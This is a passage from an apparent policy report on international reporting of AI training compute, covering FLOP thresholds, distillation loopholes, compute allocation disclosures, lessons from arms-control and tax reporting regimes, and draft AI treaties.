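Whether thresholds still work as a filter depends a good deal on where they are set. At a rent of $2 an hour, the $22 million budget in Epoch AI's illustration buys about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about twice the European threshold but less than a quarter of the 10^26 that the American states and South Korea use. The older recipe, at $202 million, would have exceeded both thresholds. A developer could therefore match a model covered by California's law and still fall outside that law, without hiding anything.

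Erben and colleagues would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time. They consider compute the best proxy available before deployment, but would not expect a fixed number of FLOP to mean a fixed level of capability. A regulator that uses compute only as a first filter can tolerate false alarms, but a dangerous model that the filter misses is a more serious problem.

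*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* offers some support for the filter. Greater efficiency lets more developers reach a given level of performance, but it also lets each developer do more with the compute it has, so the largest investors may still reach new capabilities first. GPT-5 fits this argument if the investor is OpenAI as a whole, but not if one compares only the two training runs. The argument therefore supports watching companies with a lot of compute more than it supports ranking their models.

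Legislators can also combine compute with other tests. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million. Because a model had to meet both the compute and cost thresholds, the bill was narrower than one based on compute alone and would not have covered a capable model that was cheap to train.

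An earlier draft of SB 1047 also covered models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. This would have kept pace with better training methods, but developers would have had to predict benchmark results before training. The $500 million revenue test in California's current law is much easier to apply, but it applies only to developers that have passed the compute threshold. A capability or company-size test can catch efficient models only if it is an alternative to the compute test.

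### Reporting the loss instead

OpenAI proposed another measure in November 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. Its logarithm is the model's loss:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

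On a dataset of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models less than 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR, fits a line to the figures for OpenAI's models and estimates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

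Heim and Koessler argue that more compute lowers loss, which means more capability and more risk. Loss figures alone can't show whether larger runs or better methods caused the recent fall in loss. OpenAI mainly credits long-term research and investment in compute, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. To the extent that research was responsible, training totals would understate the progress. For this reason, a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thought perplexity was a much better measure than compute alone, but was unsure it was exactly the right one.

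Perplexity has serious drawbacks as an international figure. Developers use different test data, and they could hardly all use OpenAI's private code. Pachocki himself lists the different datasets among the weaknesses, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). He also concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without lowering perplexity, so perplexity would miss much of what made GPT-5 better. An inspector also couldn't check it by counting chips. Perplexity would be a useful addition to a declaration if developers agreed on test data, but it can't replace compute.

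### The teacher that stays in the laboratory

Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, uses its outputs to train a smaller student with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and releases only the student. If generating the training data took less than 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the student stays below the European threshold, because the Commission does not count the teacher's own training. The developer can also argue that it never placed the teacher on the market. The Commission might then receive no notice of either model.

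California's law would cover the unreleased teacher, but the state would still not receive a compute figure for it.

Pistillo and Villalobos worry about a case that is harder to catch, in which the teacher is also below the threshold. The student can match or surpass its teacher and reach a level of capability that would have taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch, although no single model crosses the threshold. They recommend that regulators account for compute savings of up to about tenfold when calculating the total for a reused model. A student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then count as 2 × 10^25.

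This multiplier would close much of the loophole, but a student that learned little from its teacher could get the same adjustment as one that learned nearly everything, and "up to" ten times leaves the right number open to dispute. It would also replace a count of operations with an estimate of their value, which is much harder to audit.

A simpler fix is to list each teacher and its training total on a separate line of the student's declaration. This avoids dividing one teacher's compute among twenty students, and keeps the student's own total comparable with other models' totals.

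The extra line works less well when another developer owns the teacher model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. The ways they follow include learning from American models' outputs, adopting efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, and espionage.

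A Chinese developer that used an American teacher model would probably not know the teacher's training total, but it could name the model if it were willing to admit using it. A regulator with access to the American company's declaration could then fill in the total, which is a better argument for exchanging declarations than many of the usual ones. A developer that had broken the American company's terms of service would have an obvious reason not to name the model.

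### Reporting what all the chips did

A student model's training total will always omit failed experiments and abandoned teacher models, however carefully the developer counts. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company account for all its computing in a "verified compute allocation disclosure". They want to let companies slow AI development and prove that they are doing so, but the disclosures would also be useful to governments with other aims.

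In the first step, the company logs each job's GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip), user, chip type and time. For research jobs, it also records the code, the datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For customer jobs, it records the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into training. It also keeps transcripts of customer jobs unless the customer's agreement forbids it.

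In the second step, classification, the company converts the hours on different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much capacity stood idle. It then uses AI systems and human reviewers to separate "capabilities" research from other work. Capabilities research covers anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. It includes experiments, data generation and training, as well as the company's own use of AI for these purposes.

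In the third step, the company publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks. It also publishes its method, chip-conversion ratios, estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. In the fourth step, an independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen invent an example of how a company splits its compute, and a second version in which the company has moved compute away from capabilities research.

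| Use | Example | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer work that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 1% is not stated directly. It follows from their figure of 20% for all capabilities work in the second version.

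For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 64% of capacity is about 215 million chip-hours every two weeks. At the rate implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, that is about 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly as much as the whole Grok 4 training run. A company could use that much compute on experiments every two weeks without declaring a new model.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, describes a problem for people who want to slow AI down. If a regulator delays large training runs but not experiments, a company can keep improving its methods and then use all the improvements at once when the next run begins. Lifland has only medium confidence in his arguments, but this one seems sound. A model's training total would give no warning of the build-up.

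### What could go wrong with the split

Percentages alone don't show growth in total compute. A company could cut its capabilities share from 64% to 32% while doubling its number of chips, and still do as much capabilities research as before. The log would contain the hours needed to see this, but Dean and Larsen's example shows only percentages. An international form would also need the total hours.

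It would also be hard to work out a model's training total from the log. The proposed fields for a research job include its code and data but not the model it contributes to, so someone would have to trace which jobs contributed to the same model. Adding a field for the model would largely fix this, though many early experiments don't belong to any one model.

Classifying research as safety or capabilities is the hardest part. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities research and that many cases are borderline. An earlier post, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, was more pessimistic about letting a regulator draw this line, because most research will probably be a mixture of the two. It suggested making companies publish the code and results of whatever they called safety research, so that a company that mislabelled capabilities work would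 give it to its competitors.

Dean and Larsen make a milder request, that the company describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. With 30 independent draws, a project that used 10% of that compute would have about a 96% chance of appearing at least once, while a project that used 1% would have only a 26% chance. The method is therefore good at exposing one large mislabelled project but bad at exposing many small ones. The company would also still be writing the descriptions.

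Dean and Larsen acknowledge other weaknesses. Executives could lie, or staff could deceive them. A company could also meet the target without lying directly, by hiring an outside firm to do its capabilities work or by stretching the definitions. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities could actually be using 21%.

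On their organisation's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any given detail. That caution seems right for a first draft, and it would be a mistake to write these categories into a treaty now. Keeping the log is less speculative than publishing the split, because companies already meter much of this work and any later rule would need the records.

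### Model, company or data centre

A declaration could cover a model, a company or a data centre. The choice determines what another government can learn from it.

| Unit | What a reader learns | What a reader can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which models may need closer examination, and roughly how large their training runs were | Most experiments, compute spent on answers, and any teacher that the form doesn't ask about |
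| Company | How much computing the company uses in all, and how it divides it between research and customers | Which model the research produced, and work done by outside firms |
| Data centre | Where the chips are, and the most they could have done | What they did and for whom, and whether a run continued at another site |

Data centres are the easiest unit to inspect, but their reports are the hardest to interpret. The web page *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that GPT-4.5 needed more compute than one cluster could provide. Separate reports from each cluster would not have shown that they were working on the same model. A site's owner may also not be its user. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* describes bitter rivals working together to secure compute, and a dealer who found AI servers in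 what looked like a converted chicken coop.

Suppose a company uses 300,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, half at a site it owns and half at a site it rents, which gives it 648 million chip-hours. It trains and releases one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which takes about 98 million chip-hours. A model report would account for 15% of the available chip-hours. If the company's split matched Dean and Larsen's first example, a company report would show 415 million chip-hours of capabilities research, 317 million more than the released model used. Each site report would show 324 million chip-hours of capacity, enough for a run of 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP, but not whether anyone had trained anything there.

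An international form should probably keep the model total, which developers covered by the European threshold already calculate, and add the company's total chip-hours for research and training over the same period. The second figure would reveal large amounts of work that no model report accounts for. It would also avoid the argument about what counts as capabilities research, although the company would still have to separate research from serving customers. Companies may resist reporting this figure more than model totals, because anyone who obtained it would learn how much of their capacity goes into the next product.

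## What have annexes, protocols and opt-outs achieved in other reporting regimes?

About 97% of the jurisdictions that promised to exchange bank-account data have done so, but only about 60% of the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention submit its yearly forms. Much of the difference comes from what governments gain by reporting and lose by not reporting, although binding rules and practical help also matter. A high reporting rate doesn't prove that a regime works, because a state can file every form and still omit its most important site.

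The table compares six regimes. Some percentages count reports and others count states that have accepted a text, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Regime | Legal form | How a party can limit its duties | Participation | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Binding annex | Hardly at all, short of leaving the treaty | Every party must declare, but the share that does so on time is unclear | Inspections of plants above a set size |
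| Nuclear safeguards | Separate protocol | It doesn't conclude the Additional Protocol | 75% of states with comprehensive agreements had the Protocol in 2024 | Inspections and a yearly conclusion about each state |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Forms agreed at conferences | It doesn't send them | 60% in 2024 | No official check |
| Common Reporting Standard for bank accounts | Standard, plus agreements between tax authorities | It stays out, or doesn't activate exchange with a partner | 97% of those that committed | Tax enforcement and peer review |
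| UN climate reporting | Common tables under a treaty | Developing countries can use flexibility provisions | 67% for the first reports | Expert review and discussion with other states |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Menu of protocols | It accepts as few as two | 75% to 95%, depending on the protocol | Meetings of the parties |

### Chemicals: one annex for every party

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its parties the least choice. It forbids reservations (statements exempting a state from part of a treaty) to its articles, and permits them to its annexes only if they are compatible with the treaty's purpose. The reporting rules are in a Verification Annex that binds every party. States that stay outside also lose some trade, because parties may not trade the more sensitive industrial chemicals with them.

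Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declare plants according to which chemicals the plants handle and how much. The Convention lists chemicals of concern in three schedules, from weapons agents with few peaceful uses (Schedule 1) to chemicals that industry makes in bulk (Schedule 3). The declaration levels below come from two 2025 UK government sources, one of them titled *Chemical Weapons Convention*, and from treaty text reproduced by NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention. The inspection levels come from NACWC's *Thresholds*.

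| Chemicals | Declare above, per year | Inspection possible above, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, specially marked | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, others | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

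A plant that makes 100 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical appears in its country's declaration, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can't routinely inspect it. India's authority says inspection levels are generally ten times the declaration levels, but the ratio is exactly ten only for Schedule 2.

Companies own many of these plants, so governments need domestic law to make them report. A company reports to a national authority, and the government declares to the OPCW. According to the UK government (2016), Britain consulted its chemical industry intensively before the Convention took effect and passed an act in 1996 to implement it. Inspections follow quickly for the more sensitive plants. Under NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, a Schedule 2 plant above the inspection level is first inspected within a year of the initial declaration.

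Under OPCW (2020) guidance, states must declare planned activities at facilities that make Schedule 1 chemicals at least 90 days before the year begins, and actual activities within 90 days after it ends. Inspectors can compare the two declarations, and the second corrects any forecast that turned out wrong.

The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) explains how to report under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the OPCW revised it in 2013, 2017 and 2022. The annex that lists the chemicals is much harder to change. The parties first amended it in 2019, 22 years after the Convention took effect.

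Routine inspections check the plants that a state has declared. To look for undeclared ones, a party can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another party's territory. No party is known to have done so, probably because the demand would amount to a public accusation.

### Nuclear material: what a separate protocol adds

Nuclear safeguards are the clearest example of what inspectors lose when a state declines a protocol. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts. The treaty doesn't require the Additional Protocol, a second agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA drew up the Protocol in the 1990s, after learning that Iraq had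 hidden a weapons programme while under a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

For 2024, the IAEA counted 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, of which 137 also had the Additional Protocol. It reached its "broader conclusion", that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use, for 75 of those 137. It had not finished looking for undeclared material in another 61, so it could conclude only that their declared material remained in peaceful use. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), a repost of the IAEA's summary, also lists 31 states that had an agreement but no Protocol. The IAEA cannot draw the broader conclusion for those states, even if they declare everything.

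States with nothing to hide are probably the ones that accept the Protocol, so the 75 good results partly reflect who joined. But even among cooperative states, the IAEA can say more about those with the Protocol because it has more access to them.

The Protocol also takes a long time to produce results. In a 2026 statement for the EU, its diplomatic service, the EEAS, still counted 75 broader conclusions, with 63 evaluations continuing. Meanwhile, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had joined the Protocol in 2025, and Guinea and Somalia in 2026.

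None of these newcomers has much of a nuclear industry, but the participation figures give Somalia the same weight as Iran, which makes the Protocol look stronger than it is. Iran signed it in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily for a time, but never brought it into force. The IAEA (2025) reports that its inspectors stopped all verification in Iran when the attacks on the country's nuclear facilities began in June 2025.

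### Biology: forms without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate. In 1986 its parties agreed to exchange information each year on forms known as confidence-building measures. The six current forms cover high-security laboratories and biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, the publication of research, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. A state with nothing to report can say so on the cover sheet.

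Review conferences have called on every party to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) to submit confidence-building forms, but the Convention doesn't mention the forms, and a state that submits nothing faces no penalty. Participation took decades to reach half of the parties. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) records between 78 and 92 returns a year from 2017 to 2021, with participation first passing 50% in 2021. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) gives 106 returns for 2023 and 113 for 2024.

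Administration was poor at first. Until 2006, UN staff compiled the returns, untranslated, into a document that typically ran to more than 1,000 pages in six languages, and they had no explicit authority to send reminders. The parties then created the support unit, which writes to governments three months before each deadline. This change alone had little visible effect, and in 2011 and 2016 the parties still noted only small increases in returns.

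The faster growth in reporting coincided with more personal help for states. At a meeting in August 2025, the chief of the BWC Implementation Support Unit said it had run 55 training activities since 2022 for people from 145 states (United Nations, 2025, automatic transcript). The number of parties that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35. The unit is small, and the parties agreed in 2022 to enlarge it from three staff to four, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

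But hardly anyone seems to use the reports. At a 2024 workshop, the unit surveyed about 60 of the officials who handle their countries' forms. Only 7% regularly read other countries' reports, and 59% never or hardly ever did. The survey wasn't representative, though it should have reached the people most likely to be interested. The unit has no mandate to analyse the reports, and in 2025 about 65% of reporting states made theirs available only to other parties. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues also raise concerns about whether the submissions are complete and accurate. This may be partly because, in many countries, the official who compiles the form has no legal power to demand information from anyone else.

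Governments have struggled to replace this arrangement. Talks on a legally binding protocol began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001, and the forms have had only minor changes since 1991. A working group that decides by consensus is now trying again. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed on about 90% of the draft text by August 2026, and that Iran and Russia raised objections in recent sessions. The remaining 10% includes some of the hardest subjects. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that Russian procedural objections ended the parties' annual meeting in December 2025 on the day it opened.

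### Bank accounts: one form, many pairs of partners

Under the Common Reporting Standard, a bank identifies customers who are tax residents of another country and reports their accounts to the tax authority in its own country. That authority sends the data to the country where the customer is a tax resident. The OECD developed the standard with G20 countries in 2014, and all participating countries use the same format.

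Signing the multilateral agreement doesn't by itself start data exchange. OECD's *Automatic Exchange of Information* lists relationships that jurisdictions have activated pair by pair, including some in which data flow only one way. OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* finds that 97% of jurisdictions have delivered the exchanges they committed to. That rate is high, but it leaves out countries that never made a commitment. The OECD also counts relationships in which the necessary laws were in place but no bank found a relevant account, which is fair because accurately reporting that there are no such accounts is still reporting.

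The exchanges now cover 171 million accounts worth nearly €13 trillion, according to RegFollower, a tax news service. It also reports that tax-transparency measures as a whole have brought governments around €135 billion in additional revenue.

The United States hasn't joined the Common Reporting Standard, but its Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010 makes foreign banks report their American customers or have 30% withheld from certain payments from the United States. Many governments have agreements to pass on this information, and some get data in return, though less than they send. A Czech bank therefore has to follow both systems, and RegFollower (2025) lists both in its account of the Czech rules. Because few banks can do without access to American markets, the United States gets most of what it wants without adopting the standard.

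Updates to the standard have spread unevenly. By 3 March 2026, 72 jurisdictions had signed the addendum for exchanging data under the revised version (RegFollower, 2026), while the Czech list of exchange partners has 159 entries. These figures are only roughly comparable, because some partners exchange data under EU law or bilateral treaties, but they suggest that the old and new versions will coexist for some time.

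### Climate: common tables with room for weaker administrations

The Paris Agreement requires countries to report their emissions and their progress towards their climate targets every two years. They use common tables, so a reader can compare Brazil's emissions with Japan's line by line. The rules are weaker for some other subjects. In treaty language, "shall" creates a duty and "should" does not. PATPA's *Topic 1.1. Transparency Outlook* explains that every country "should" report on adaptation, and that developed countries "shall" report the support they provide.

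The first Biennial Transparency Reports were due by the end of 2024. Pingault and Martius (2025), in *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC*, counted 105 by late February 2025, and all 90 missing reports were due from countries outside the treaty's list of industrialised states. PATPA, a partnership that helps governments with this reporting, later counted 130, 88 of them from developing countries. This implies that just under 60% of developing countries had reported, compared with all developed countries.

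The UN climate regime offers two kinds of leniency. The least developed countries and small island states can report at their discretion, as UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* explains. Other developing countries must report but can use less demanding rules where they lack capacity, for instance by covering fewer gases. They have to name the rule they are relaxing, explain why, and estimate when their reporting will improve, so readers can tell a known gap from a concealed one. Sustainability Magazine's *COP30* found that 47 of the 66 developing countries that reported used at least one of these provisions, mostly for emissions inventories and projections.

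Full discretion seems to reduce reporting much more. Global Issues' *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62* (2025) quotes a UN official who counted 15 reports by June 2025 from the more than 70 least developed and small island states. These countries also have the fewest officials to write a report, so discretion alone can't explain the low figure.

Outside experts review each country's report, and other governments then discuss that country's progress. The process needs a lot of people. UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026) records 87 experts at one meeting. There are no fines, and the compliance committee can only help countries or try to persuade them.

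### Conventional weapons: choose at least two

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons goes furthest in allowing selective adoption. The main treaty contains general provisions, and separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins and can add others later. The protocols on mines and on explosive remnants of war provide for yearly national reports. It is unclear what share of parties submits these reports, and no inspectorate checks them.

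UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list kept by the UN's disarmament office, showed 128 parties in March 2025.

| Text | Parties | Share of the 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol I, fragments that X-rays can't detect | 121 | 95% |
| Protocol III, incendiary weapons | 117 | 91% |
| Protocol IV, blinding lasers | 111 | 87% |
| Amended Protocol II, mines and booby-traps | 107 | 84% |
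| Protocol V, explosive remnants of war | 99 | 77% |
| Original Protocol II | 96 | 75% |
| Amendment extending the treaty to civil wars | 90 | 70% |

Most parties accept far more than the minimum of two protocols. The most widely accepted one bans a weapon that hardly anyone uses. Clearing unexploded munitions can be expensive, and far fewer parties have accepted the protocol that covers it, though this may be partly because it is also the newest.

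The two versions of the mines protocol are more of a warning. At least 11 parties have accepted the amended version without the original, and other states may have done the reverse. To find out which rules apply between two countries, someone has to check what each has accepted. The minimum of two protocols also doesn't ensure that parties choose the same two. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (June 2024 edition) lists Antigua and Barbuda as having accepted the protocols on undetectable fragments, incendiary weapons and lasers, but neither version of the one on mines.

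### Why some regimes get more reports

Legal obligation seems mainly to speed up reporting. Climate reporting reached 67% in its first round under the new rules, while the voluntary biological forms took 34 years to reach 50%. But developed countries had already been filing emissions inventories under older UN rules since the 1990s, so their perfect record may be due as much to practice as to the wording of the Paris Agreement.

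The case for attaching consequences to non-reporting is stronger. Governments' desire for tax revenue can't fully explain why bank reporting succeeds. The Cayman Islands has no income tax and doesn't ask for data in return, yet it sends data to other countries. It gains little from the exchange itself, but being on the EU's blacklist of uncooperative tax jurisdictions could hurt it considerably. Outside pressure can evidently make up for a lack of interest when the countries applying it control access to something valuable.

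Practical help is the best explanation for the recent growth in biological reports. Returns rose by at most 14 from 2017 to 2021 and by 21 in the next three years, when the training programme was fully under way. The covid-19 pandemic also made governments more interested in biological risks over roughly the same period, and nobody has separated the two effects. But the pandemic can't easily explain why so many states submitted a first report after three decades without one, since they had often lacked someone who knew how to fill in the form.

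A state's stake in biology explains little about whether it reports. China, India and Russia, which have large biological industries, reported every year from 2017 to 2021, but so did Bhutan and Liechtenstein. Indonesia, which has a major state-owned vaccine maker, did not report in any of those years. Habit and a competent official may matter more than the size of the industry.

A secretariat needs the authority to act when a report is missing or poor. The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit can send reminders and offer training, but it can't question the answers it receives. The OECD reviews each jurisdiction and follows up on its recommendations. OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025) reports that, in 25 jurisdictions under closer monitoring, 83% of recommendations were addressed or in progress. Only 29% had been addressed, and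 the figures concern a sister standard on information requests, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

### How far this carries over to compute

Training compute is most like chemicals and bank accounts, because private companies hold it. The reporting regimes for both work through domestic laws that require firms to report to their own governments. Without such a law, an American official preparing an international compute return would have to rely on whatever companies volunteered, as many of the officials who fill in the biological forms do.

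The banking standard is probably the better practical model. It handles confidential data about named customers in a common electronic format, and a tax authority can compare a bank's report with what the taxpayer declared. A regulator could likewise compare a compute provider's report with a developer's declaration. However, compute reporting offers no equivalent of the €135 billion. A government would get useful early warning of foreign training runs, but it would have to disclose its own developers' plans in exchange. American absence would also do far more damage to a compute exchange, which would miss most of the largest developers, whereas the banking standard covers 171 million accounts without the United States.

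The chemical regime's two levels of threshold would work well for AI. A low threshold for declaration and a higher one for inspection would let officials see a developer approaching the frontier without sending inspectors to every data centre. The regime's annex, however, changes far too slowly. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 22 years to change their list, but when the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a threshold aimed at them is out of date by a factor of 125 after three years. The handbook, revised three times in nine years, is closer to the pace required, although even that looks slow for AI.

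The main lesson of nuclear safeguards applies fully to AI compute reporting. Inspectors who see only what a state has declared can at best confirm that the declaration is correct, and they need wider access to judge whether it is complete. But compute inspectors can't take as long as the IAEA does. The IAEA can spend years evaluating one country because nuclear material stays dangerous for a very long time, whereas a data centre may replace most of its chips before an evaluation of that length ends.

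Climate reporting is less useful as a model for dealing with limited capacity, since the few states with frontier developers have the resources to report. Its treatment of missing information is more useful. A government that refused to reveal the location of its data centres could still be required to name the missing entry, give a reason and suggest when it might supply the information. This would suit commercial secrets better than military ones, which no government will promise to reveal by a certain date.

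The conventional weapons treaty calls for the most caution as a model for compute reporting. Its minimum of two protocols brought states in, but a similar rule for compute would let each state choose the two modules it found least burdensome. Counting rules will also need to be amended often. If every amendment required fresh consent from each state, the parties would soon be using different versions, and their totals would no longer be comparable.

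Compute is also concentrated in far fewer countries than laboratories or bank accounts, which makes participation rates especially misleading. Suppose 150 of 195 states joined a compute exchange without the United States and China, and nearly all of them truthfully reported that nobody on their territory had trained a frontier model. Participation would be 77%, higher than for the biological forms or the first climate reports, but the exchange would contain almost nothing about frontier training. The share of the world's AI chips in reporting states would be a much better measure of success.

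## How could a common annex or protocol for AI compute be built?

Governments could build on existing texts. Draft treaties already define units and chips, European law already requires the core information a declaration would contain, and other treaties let governments update a technical annex without a new round of ratifications. But most of the AI drafts also ban training above some limit, so governments that only want to exchange figures would have to extract the parts they need.

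### The drafts so far

*International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews a draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote in 2023. Parties would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, regulate those above 10^21, and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper limit. They would also report the size and location of their large concentrations of advanced hardware, but the draft has no form for these reports. The treaty would take effect after only two ratifications, so the United States and China could start it by themselves, as could two countries with little AI compute, such as Malta and Fiji.

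Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much more detailed text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI that far outperforms people. Their agreement would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, a state would have to show a new international body the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. Renting the chips for a 10^22 FLOP run costs about $12,000 at recent prices, which university projects can afford, so inspectors could spend much of their time reviewing those projects.

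Scher and colleagues also include a chip register. Within 120 days, each state lists every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, giving its location, the type and number of chips, serial numbers where available, and how the chips are connected. It updates the list at least every 90 days and announces any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published a related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An important difference is who sees a declaration. Under *Article IV* of the book's treaty, the international agency keeps declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation, in which case it informs every party. Scher and colleagues would pass everything to the United States and China, unfiltered. Their approach is more realistic about what the two powers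 would demand, but it would give both of them the training plans of a British or Indian developer.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* also proposes its own treaty. It calls the treaty conditional because training above a compute threshold could proceed if audits found the risk acceptable. Cloud providers would report how much compute their customers use. This comes closest to a reporting regime, but the proposal doesn't specify the threshold or a counting rule. A network of national AI safety institutes would set both, so the parties would sign before knowing what they had to count.

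A framework convention leaves even more to be decided later. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* defines it as a treaty that begins with loosely specified obligations and fills them in later through protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, proposes one for AI with nine possible protocols, covering shared benefits, global risks and decisions about advanced AI. Under this proposal, only a joint international laboratory could develop AI above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could go above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety mechanisms existed. A compute annex could be attached to one of the protocols on risk, but because the proposal describes its thresholds only in words, someone would still have to turn "tolerable" into a number.

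Villalobos and Maas (2024) warn that such a convention could stay empty. They suggest that from the start it should list the protocols, with a timetable for negotiating each, and include specific obligations wherever states already agree. Rules for counting operations seem a good candidate for early agreement, since no country's interests depend on whether the total includes recomputation.

### Three definitions of one FLOP

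The drafts define the unit of compute differently. Miotti and Wasil define a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Scher and colleagues use the number of operations performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. The European Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of bit length.

Suppose a developer performs 10^24 operations in an 8-bit format. The Commission's total is 10^24. Scher and colleagues' total is the same, because they use the higher of the raw count and the 16-bit equivalent, which is 5 × 10^23. Converting to 32-bit operations by length gives 2.5 × 10^23, but Miotti and Wasil's text doesn't say whether to convert, so a lawyer could argue that none of the 8-bit operations count. If the 10^24 operations were in a 32-bit format instead, Scher and colleagues' total would double to 2 × 10^24, while the other totals would be 10^24.

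Chips are easier, because MIRI's two texts use a formula that already takes the length of the numbers into account:

TPP = 2 × M × b

Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × M × b, where M is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second, in trillions, and b is the length of the numbers in bits. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains two operations. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. An A100 performs 312 trillion, which gives 4,992, or about 0.32 of an H100. The limit of 16 H100s is therefore equivalent to about 50 A100s.

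The sister texts differ slightly even here. *Article II* of the book's treaty rounds the H100 up to 990 trillion operations a second, which gives a TPP of 15,840. The 0.1% gap is harmless, but it shows how easily two versions of a definition diverge when nobody maintains a master copy. Both texts also leave the precise definition of an AI chip to a future annex.

### Limits a thousand times apart

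*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them. Only four give numerical thresholds.

| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above | Limits on the speed of a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
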